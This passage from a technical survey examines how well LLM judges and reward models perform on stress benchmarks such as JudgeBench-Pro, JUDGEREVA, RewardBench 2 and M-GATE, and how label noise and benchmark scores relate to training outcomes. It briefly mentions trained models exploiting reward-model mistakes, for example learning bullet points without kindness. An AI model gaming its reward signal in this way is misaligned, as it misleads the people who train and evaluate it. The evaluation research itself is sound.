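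The same method produced JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench with 1,178 pairs checked by strong models and people. Four of the five strong judges Lai and colleagues tried did no better than guessing. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on both versions. The table gives the share of pairs each judge got right in both answer orders.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
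|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 7.5% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but their scores drop by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on JudgeBench but was less than half as accurate as Sonnet on JudgeBench-Pro. Haiku's 15.6% there is below the 25% expected from guessing independently each time, so the added material must have drawn it towards the incorrect answers.

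The rewriting also undoes JudgeBench's control for style. GPT-4o wrote both original answers, but only the incorrect one has been rewritten, so the two now differ in style in a way that favors the incorrect answer. JudgeBench-Pro therefore measures how well a judge resists misleading presentation as well as how well it checks an answer.

### Four planted errors

JudgeBench's answer key shows which answer is wrong but not what kind of mistake it contains. Li, Liu and colleagues built JUDGEREVA to control this. They took questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, each with a known correct answer. GPT-4o expanded the short answers into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed version of each with one of four errors:

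- Invented fact: a plausible claim with no support, such as a made-up statistic.
- Reversed logic: one relationship turned round, such as cause and effect.
- Overclaim: a cautious statement made absolute.
- Omission: a necessary condition left out, such as a warning about who must not take a drug.

There are 523 items for each error, or 2,092 in total. Each item has a plain version, a polished version in more formal language, and a padded version in which the flawed answer is about twice as long. The judges saw every version with the two answers in both orders.

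The researchers report eight separate results for each judge, which they call a conditional accuracy profile. Four are the judge's accuracy on each of the four errors. Three measure whether the judge stays correct when the style, length or order changes, and the eighth measures whether the reasons it gives for a correct verdict identify the planted error. The table shows part of this profile for the full set. The last column is the share of items the judge got right in both the plain and the padded version.

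| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Right despite padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 62% |
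| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 51% |

Requiring the judge to be right in both orders matters most for weak judges. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of items but was right in both on only 61.0%, so a test of consistency alone would have counted its repeated mistakes as successes.

### Two hard subsets

Most judges scored above 90% on most of the eight measures, which made the judges difficult to tell apart. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore made two hard subsets.

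The first contains the 245 plain items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong when the correct answer came first. This is circular, but it does less harm than selecting by one model's errors, as Phang and colleagues did. All seven judges got the 1,847 discarded items right in that order, so removing them takes the same number of correct verdicts from each judge and can't change which one made the fewest mistakes, though it does lower their scores. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on invented facts was 67% on the full set but 12.5% on this subset, and the second figure mostly reflects how the researchers chose the items. A new judge would also have an unfair advantage, because any mistakes it made on the discarded items wouldn't count.

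For the second subset, the researchers sampled about 288 plain items and had Gemini 2.5 Pro make them harder. It added a minor flaw to each correct answer, and one or two true statements to each flawed answer without removing the planted error. This worked for 139 items. The researchers didn't use judges' verdicts to choose the items, so a low score on this subset doesn't come from selecting items that judges had already failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.3% and GPT-4o-mini 51.1%.

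This way of avoiding circular selection had drawbacks. The subset has only 30 to 39 items for each error, so the confidence interval for one judge's accuracy on omissions is about 30 points wide. The five best judges scored between 68% and 76% overall, too close to rank reliably with a sample this small. More than half of the attempts failed, and the items that Gemini managed to change may not represent the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the judges, though it came only third.

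The labels for hardened pairs are probably also less certain. Only one answer in a plain pair has a known error, but both answers in a hardened pair have flaws and the worse one has extra true information, so the label depends on how serious the planted error is.

A tester who has found a failure mode from judges' errors can often avoid circular selection with less work by making new cases of the same kind and keeping all of them. JUDGEREVA's full set already does this for its four errors, so GPT-4o-mini's 67% on the 523 invented facts is a fair estimate of how well it detects errors written this way. The tester can also use some judges to choose the cases and report scores only for the other judges, as RubricEval allows. That works less well if the two groups make many of the same errors.

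### Facts and omissions

The main finding is that the judges best at spotting invented facts tended to be the worst at spotting omissions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.86, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on invented facts and last on omissions, while GPT-4o-mini ranked last on invented facts and was among the best on omissions. Sonnet's overall accuracy of 97% doesn't show this weakness, so a hospital worried about missing warnings would choose the wrong judge if it went by overall accuracy alone.

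The coefficient is uncertain because it rests on seven judges, six of which scored between 92% and 95% on omissions, so a few items could change their order. On the subset that Gemini hardened, the correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy on omissions was weaker, at −0.33. Li, Liu and colleagues describe these correlations as applying only to these seven judges. Sonnet's low score is firmer evidence because it is six points below the next-lowest score, on 523 items.

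Weak judges' high scores on omissions may reflect a preference for long answers, so they don't show that these judges are better at noticing what is missing. Leaving out a condition usually makes an answer shorter, so a judge that favors length will tend to choose the complete one. The three judges that padding misled most, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all scored at least 94% on omissions. On the hardened pairs, where the flawed answer also had extra material, Llama and GPT-4o-mini still ranked first and second, but their scores of 56.7% and 51.7% were close to guessing. The other judges, including GPT-4o at 36.7%, scored below 40%. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that they favored the extra facts or that some labels are wrong.

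Sonnet's omission errors also depend heavily on the order of the answers. When the correct answer came first, only 39 of the 523 omission items misled any judge, so Sonnet's error rate was at most 7.5%. Its average error rate over both orders was about 14%, so it must have been wrong at least 20% of the time when the correct answer came second. Sonnet may often detect little difference between the two answers and then default to the first.

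A judge may instead notice the omission but give it little weight. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities, so much of their disagreement came from how they weighed the qualities. In JUDGEREVA, judges had to choose the better answer overall, and the prompt did not specify how much a missing condition should count. Asking separately about missing conditions would help distinguish a judge that overlooks them from one that considers them minor.

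### Did the generating model gain as a judge?

Li, Liu and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4o had an advantage in recognising the flawed answers, all of which it had written. It ranked sixth of the seven judges, and scored below the average of the five judges from other companies on everything except omissions. This doesn't rule out a small advantage, since GPT-4o might have ranked just as low on errors it hadn't written.

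Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote new flawed answers for 200 of the JUDGEREVA items, using the same instructions. Every judge did worse on Claude's errors, by 17.8 points on average, and accuracy on invented facts fell by as much as 40 points. The order of the judges hardly changed, except on omissions. The correlation between their rankings on the original errors and on Claude's was 1.00 for invented facts, 0.91 for reversed logic and 0.84 for overclaims, but 0.25 for omissions. GPT-4o's accuracy on invented facts fell by 38 points, about as much as Llama's (40) and GPT-4o-mini's (37). If GPT-4o had benefited greatly from judging its own errors, its accuracy should have fallen more than theirs.

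The model that generated the answers was at a disadvantage when judging them in JudgeBench, but not noticeably in JUDGEREVA, probably because the errors have different origins. JudgeBench's incorrect answers are genuine mistakes, which the model may repeat when judging. In JUDGEREVA, the model started with the correct answer and was instructed to make it wrong.

The comparison also casts doubt on the measure of difficulty. GPT-4o had rated how subtle each error was from 1 to 5, and tried again if the rating was below 4. It gave the two models' errors almost the same average, 3.82 for its own and 3.88 for Claude's, although Claude's were much harder to detect. A judge's accuracy on "invented facts" thus depends on which model invented them, and a judge that scores 97% on this set may score lower on another model's errors.

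### Edits that should change a verdict, and edits that should not

A judge should change its verdict when an edit makes a good answer bad, and keep it when an edit changes only the layout. Testing just one of these can mislead, because a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass every test with harmless edits while missing all the harmful ones.

The software in *Judge Reliability Harness*, from the research organisation RAND, produces both kinds of edit. It tests whether a judge detects real changes by having a language model rewrite a response so that the correct verdict is reversed. The harmless edits change the spacing, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter. The software also submits unchanged copies, because some judges give different verdicts on identical text.

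RAND's researchers tested four judges with it. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one on two sets of responses to dangerous requests, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on PERSUADE, a set of school essays that the judges scored from 1 to 6.

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% | 35% to 53% |
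| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Layout changes generally did more damage than paraphrases, but the reverse was true on FORTRESS. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score about as often after layout changes as on unchanged copies, so the low figures there don't show that layout caused errors. The judges also missed half of the reversed verdicts on FORTRESS, which is perhaps the most worrying result. But most of these tests used only about ten items each, too few to settle any of these comparisons.

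How well a judge balances ignoring harmless edits and catching harmful ones can also depend on how large a drop in grade counts as a change of verdict. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, and its grade falls from 8 to 7 after a harmless edit and from 8 to 5 after a harmful one. The judge fails the harmless test if any drop counts, fails the harmful test if only a drop of at least four points counts, and passes both if the cut-off is two points. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore recommends comparing judges over the whole range of cut-offs, or at cut-offs where they are equally sensitive to real changes.

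RAND tested judges on AgentHarm, a set of records of AI agents handling harmful requests. It altered 16 records to break the grading rules and 16 others to satisfy them. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the violations and accepted 15 of the corrected records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 14 and accepted 12. Both judges had the same overall accuracy, 26 of 32 records, but Opus missed more violations and Gemini reported more that weren't there. With so few records, chance could explain the difference.

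## A stress benchmark checked against use: RewardBench 2

JudgeBench and JUDGEREVA compare a judge's verdicts with labels that the testers trust. A high score on them doesn't prove that the judge will work well in practice. Researchers have checked whether reward models that score well on benchmarks also perform well in their two main uses, both of which have measurable results.

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores are also used to train the language model, usually through an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

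Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or a strong language model preferred one to the other. Training adjusts the scores r1 and r2 until they fit those preferences under the formula

P(first answer is better) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another thus has a 73% chance of being better, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

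### The first RewardBench and RM-Bench

*RewardBench*, released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, was the first benchmark for reward models. It consists of pairs of answers, one better than the other, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Some of the worse answers have flaws that the paper calls subtle but verifiable, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact.

Strong reward models soon had little room left to improve their scores on the original RewardBench. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a model with 3 billion parameters scored 90.9. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for models others had released.

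RM-Bench, also from 2024, reuses RewardBench's prompts but controls for style. Each prompt has a correct answer and one with a subtle error, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. Both answers have the same style in the three "normal" pairs, the correct answer is more elaborate in the three "easy" pairs, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for several reward models.

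| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first two models are equally good at spotting errors when style is equal, but the first does worse than guessing when the wrong answer looks better. Most of this difference is lost in their averages, because a bias towards elaborate answers raises the easy score while it lowers the hard one. *Patterning in Practice* trained a reward model to be less biased, and its hard score rose by 10.2 points but its average by only 1.7.

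The 96.0% score leaves RM-Bench little room to measure further improvement, and it may overstate how good the model is. Land and Bikel found that a reward model from the same Skywork family agreed unusually often with labels that were probably wrong.

### Six domains and how the team checked them

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be a harder test that would also predict how useful a reward model is. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished ones that people had typed into a chat service and agreed to share. Earlier benchmarks mostly took their prompts from published tests, which developers also use to evaluate the finished language model, so any agreement between a benchmark's scores and those evaluations could come from shared questions. The team compared its prompts with twenty widely used tests and made sure none overlapped.

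| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the worse answers | How the team checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Two language models had to agree; people checked a sample |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is wrong | Majority vote among models' answers, then people |
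| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should refuse | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | They are not among the valid answers | People |

None of these steps keeps an item because a reward model failed on it, so the low scores don't come from circular selection. The team also controlled for other differences between answers by taking all four answers to each instruction-following prompt from the same model. Otherwise a judge would have to decide whether a poor answer that obeys the rule is better than a good one that breaks it.

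The factuality labels are less certain than most. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Claude had therefore chosen the labelled answer on every remaining item, yet it scored only 73.3% when the team later tested it as a judge. A different prompt may explain this, but the low score also suggests that many of Claude's original choices were unstable.

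Some of the factual errors are natural, and others come from models that the team instructed to make subtle mistakes. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, so a test made only of planted errors could overestimate how well a scorer detects natural ones.

Safety labels depend partly on values. RewardBench 2 leaves out the most contested categories, but one of its published examples treats refusing to explain how to build a tattoo gun as the right answer, and some people would disagree. Most current models refused properly, so many of the wrong answers had to come from weak models or from tricking better ones.

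The focus domain uses LLMBar's method. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers instead discuss its effects on the environment, international relations and public opinion.

### One right answer among four

Outside the ties domain, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the right one highest. This lowers the chance baseline from 50% to 25%.

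Each item is more informative when lucky guesses are rarer. In the earlier item response theory calculation, lowering only the guessing rate reduces the number of items needed to tell apart the two scorers with abilities 1 and 2. When items match their abilities, it takes about 52 four-way items instead of 94 pairs. When items are much too hard for both, it takes about 3,100 four-way items instead of 8,900 pairs. The lower guessing rate therefore helps most on difficult items, but items that are far too hard remain inefficient.

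Adding wrong answers also lowers scores. Suppose a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly. If it recognises the right answer 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, its four-way score is 85%. If instead it has an independent 90% chance of getting each of the three comparisons right, its four-way score is only about 73% (0.9³). Real models probably fall between these cases. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned the benchmark into pairs, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1%, compared with 79.5% on the four-way test. Differences in prompts and in the treatment of ties may explain part of that gap.

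### Questions with several right answers

Many questions have more than one right answer, and a reward model that strongly prefers some of them over others can do harm. The ties domain tests for this with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

Suppose a reward model gives three right answers, "red", "green" and "violet", scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and gives a wrong answer, "pink", 3.9. The model passes the first part of the test because every right answer scores above every wrong one. It fails the second part, which requires the gap between right and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the right ones, because the gap is 0.3 and the spread is 0.8. A model that gives the right answers 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, and "pink" 3.0, passes both parts. The domain's score is a weighted combination of the two results.

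In reinforcement learning, the first reward model would push a language model more strongly towards always answering "red" than towards replacing "pink" with "violet". Ordinary pairs can't reveal this because they never include two right answers.

### How hard is it now?

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. For a model that scored 90% on the old pairs, the four-way format alone could account for 5 to 17 points of such a drop, by the calculation above. The rest reflects harder material or less opportunity to tune to the test.

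Difficulty also varies by domain. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original results with 84.1% overall, scored 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instruction following. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 ties prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

Scores have risen little since then. In *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1% as an ordinary judge, 85.0% with a written grading procedure and a library of criteria and checking tools, and 86.0% when it also received resources specific to each item.

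Some other scores published as RewardBench 2 results aren't comparable with these. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item into three pairs, which brings the chance baseline back to 50%. GPT-5 scored 93.4% on the paired version that Lai and colleagues used. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the ties domain, and *VERA* (2026) keeps it but ignores the gaps between scores. *VERA* warns that its overall averages therefore aren't comparable with published ones either.

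Results for single domains are useful to developers whatever the overall average. *VERA* reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge's safety accuracy fell from 81% to 50% after it was adapted to new preference data. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two datasets separately. One version scored 74.3% on factuality and 71.3% on focus, while the other scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Their overall averages, 63.5% and 66.7%, give little hint of these different weaknesses. Training on both datasets raised the average to 68.2%.

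### Predicting best-of-16 selection

To test whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its usefulness, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The average quality of the picked answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

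Scores in a domain also predicted results on tests of related skills. The mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. The focus and ties domains predicted less, but none of the seven tests measures those skills directly, so this isn't evidence that the two domains are useless.

The 0.87 correlation was measured under favourable conditions. The team deliberately used a weak language model, because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, so it mattered little which answer was chosen. The reward models also varied widely in quality. The paper lists every score for 17 of them, and the correlation across those 17 is about 0.9. The team had deliberately spoiled three of the 17 by training them on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.65, so they inflate it much as the outliers did in WMT's 2019 contest.

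### Seventeen training runs

Each of the same 17 reward models supplied the signal for a reinforcement-learning run. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the nine tests used to evaluate the trained models. The table groups the reward models by the model they were built from and by whether their training prompts matched those of the run.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
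|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from Tulu, other prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three from Tulu, reversed preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

Benchmark scores among the first nine differed by almost 19 points, with practically no effect on the trained model. The three built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but they barely improved the model they trained. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting point did not close the gap.

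Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the result of training is about 0.7. Without the three spoiled models, it is about −0.7. The benchmark can identify a reward model bad enough to ruin training, but among decent ones, higher scores were, if anything, associated with worse training results. The negative correlation depends on only five mismatched models and a single starting model, so it may not hold elsewhere. Still, RewardBench 2 is a clear example of a stress benchmark that predicts how well a scorer works in one use but not in another.

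The three Llama-based models also scored highly on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, so the problem isn't unique to RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the published reward model itself.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

RewardBench 2 is a series of best-of-four selections, so it naturally predicts best-of-16 performance. Both depend only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection. Reinforcement learning also depends on the scores being far enough apart.

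Suppose a language model writes a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, another 0.51 and 0.49. Both have 100% accuracy. But training depends on how far each answer's score is from the average. That distance is 0.4 for the first reward model and 0.01 for the second, so the language model learns much more slowly from the second.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared difference between the scores of the language model's answers and their mean. It is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. The second model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its bound is about 12 times higher. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't always fix this, because a reward model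 may give very different answers widely separated scores and still barely distinguish the ones a particular language model tends to write. For the same reason, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor one for another.

They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an established reward model in place of true human preferences. The table shows three of the reward models they tried.

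| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't always negatively related to the gain. Accuracy also matters more in long runs, where the language model has time to exploit the reward model's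 mistakes.

The first two rows suggest that benchmarks can also mislead when their answers come from other models. Such a benchmark would put the second reward model 13 points ahead, although it is less accurate on the answers it would have to score in training. Something similar may have happened with the Llama-based models in the 17 runs, but Malik and colleagues did not report those models' reward variance or accuracy on Tulu's own answers.

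Individual errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score usually matters little if the language model rarely writes the answer, or if the score is below average. Some errors even help. If a model often writes half-right programs and rarely writes working ones, rewarding the half-right programs can keep it from progressing beyond them, so scoring them too low can speed up learning. The researchers devised versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. These usually predicted the result of training better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

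A judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that scored almost the same on their paired version of RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B (87.9%) and RRM-32B (88.5%). A language model trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's collapsed. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its stated reason didn't match a reference explanation in 36.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge may prefer a kind reply because it has bullet points, and a model trained on its verdicts can then learn to use bullet points without being kind. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and compared the judges' reasons with them, so the exact percentages depend on that model's judgments. Two training runs also can't establish what caused the collapse, but they show that near-equal scores don't guarantee similar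 training results.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) applied the same kind of check to a test of individual preferences. Its 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society each come with criteria that matter to the person asking. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash wrote an answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the second kind about 1.5.

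The highest score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash. The models in this test saw neither the criteria nor the person's history, so they lacked the information that decides which answer is right. Ma and colleagues nevertheless present the gap between that score and 100% as a failure of current reward models. With the criteria in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but it doesn't show that a scorer could reach such scores without the criteria.

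The models probably beat guessing because the preferred answers were also somewhat better in general. Raters gave the preferred answers an average helpfulness score of 4.9 or more, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. A simple classifier that used only style features, such as the frequency of common words, reached 61% to 65%, not far below many of the reward models. Giving the reward models a person's raw history made them worse, but converting that history into a list of likely criteria first usually helped.

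To check the benchmark against downstream use, Ma and colleagues used six reward models with a very small language model, for both best-of-16 selection and PPO. The Spearman correlation between the benchmark's ranking and the ranking by usefulness was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations are weak, though higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised tests. With only six models, a random order would do at least as well about a third of the time for selection and a quarter of the time for PPO.

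The correlation is uncertain because it has only six points, even though, as Ma and colleagues point out, each model's accuracy rests on hundreds of items and is therefore precise. They also report measures that emphasise the top of the ranking. These look much better (0.92 for selection and 0.93 for PPO, where 1 is perfect), mainly because InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both uses. The smallest InternLM2 model came last on the benchmark but second in both uses, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected it first.

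## How to tell whether a stress benchmark is hard enough

Low scores alone don't prove that a stress benchmark is a good test. If someone labelled its pairs by tossing a coin, every scorer would get about 50%, however good the scorer was.

In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), six language models wrote test questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and ten models answered them. Automatic checks and a reviewing model removed between 3.5% and 14.1% of each writer's questions because they were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or broke the required format. The more of a writer's questions were removed, the less well its remaining questions tended to separate strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests are hard because of their defects, which they call "difficulty-by-corruption". The correlation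 is weak evidence for this, because it rests on six writers and falls to about −0.15 without the best of them, but the paper's advice to publish the share of broken questions beside the scores is still sound.

Replies in the wrong format can also be mistaken for wrong answers. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked 53 language models to say in one word whether sentences in 30 languages contained a grammatical error. With reasoning on, 35.5% of Grok 4.20's replies did not begin with a clear yes or no. Marking those replies wrong would have suggested a huge loss of ability. The team instead passed them to another model, which recovered the intended answer every time. Grok's accuracy still fell from 60% to 49%, so reasoning had made its verdicts worse.

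### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a scorer orders a share a of pairs correctly, and a share n of the labels are wrong, independently of the scorer's own mistakes. The scorer gets a point when it and the label are both right, or both wrong, so

measured score = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n.

| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 15% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 85% | 70% |
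| 90% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The top row shows the ceiling, which is the score a faultless scorer would get. Headroom is the gap between that ceiling and the best score so far. If 15% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the ceiling is 85%, so a leader at 83% leaves only two points of headroom.

Noise of this kind lowers a good scorer's measured score more than a poor one's. Solving the formula for a gives (measured score − n) / (1 − 2n). With 15% of labels wrong, a scorer with a measured score of 55% is actually right about 57% of the time, which is still poor. The formula also limits how many labels can be wrong, because no measured score can fall below n. If any scorer has a measured score of only 10%, at most about 10% of the labels are wrong.

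All this assumes that the scorer's errors are independent of errors in the labels. A scorer that makes the same mistakes as the labels can score above the ceiling. This could happen with o3 on RubricEval, because o3's judgments helped set the labels.

To estimate n, the percentage of labels that are wrong, people can relabel a random sample. If they find 15 wrong labels among 100, the true share is probably between 9% and 23%, so the ceiling on accuracy is probably between 77% and 91%. The sample has to come from the finished benchmark, because selecting hard cases raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 3% of candidate sentences are mislabelled, and a tester keeps only sentences where at least two of five models disagree with the label. If each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the tester keeps about 26% of the correctly labelled sentences but 99% of the mislabelled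 ones, because a model that judges a mislabelled sentence correctly disagrees with its label. About 10% of the labels in the finished benchmark are then wrong.

M-GATE selected sentences this way, so its review process mattered a good deal. Professional linguists wrote the sentences and were paid only for those that fooled at least two of five models, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. Two other linguists then checked each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and either could reject it. About one sentence in six failed this review. Some wrong labels probably remain, though nobody knows how many. The reviewers could see each other's verdicts, so their agreement isn't a measure of accuracy. M-GATE then kept the sentences that had fooled the most models, which would again concentrate any remaining mistakes.

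### Enough cases to see a rare failure

If a scorer fails on 2% of cases, the probability that it gets through n randomly drawn cases without a failure is 0.98^n. This drops below 5% at n = 149, so a tester needs 149 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For the same chance of seeing at least five, enough to begin to describe the failure, the tester needs about 460.

A scorer that makes no mistakes in n cases could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as about 3/n. This is the 95% upper confidence bound, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. The bound is about 6% for 50 cases and 1% for 300. JUDGEREVA's hardened subset has 30 to 39 items for each type of error, so even a perfect score on one type would be compatible with a failure rate of 8% to 10%.

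Label noise makes rare failures harder to find. If 15% of the labels in a set of 149 cases are wrong, a scorer that fails 2% of the time disagrees with the label about 25 times, and a tester has to read all 25 cases to find the roughly three where the scorer is wrong. When failures are rare, checking labels may therefore be a better use of money than adding cases.

The cases must also be independent. Five hundred pairs from one template, with only the names and numbers changed, may test little more than a single pair does. To guard against this, M-GATE let each linguist use a particular error in at most two sentences.

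### The same task without the trap

A low score means more if the same scorers do well on easier cases of the same task. M-GATE includes such a control set. Its task is to detect errors, so the models it tests act as scorers. The benchmark has 100 sentences for each language, and half of them contain an error. In one Finnish sentence, for example, the word for "to Thailand" has the wrong case ending.

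Burkert and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts match the labels. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every verdict is wrong. On the selected sentences, 29 of the 53 models scored 0 or less even at their best settings. The team then tested five models on 541 other sentences by the same linguists, which had passed the same review but had fooled at most one of the five models used for selection.

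| Model | MCC on control sentences | MCC on selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

These results show that the models understood the question, gave answers the program could parse, and knew the languages well enough to catch many errors. The low scores must therefore come from something particular to the selected sentences.

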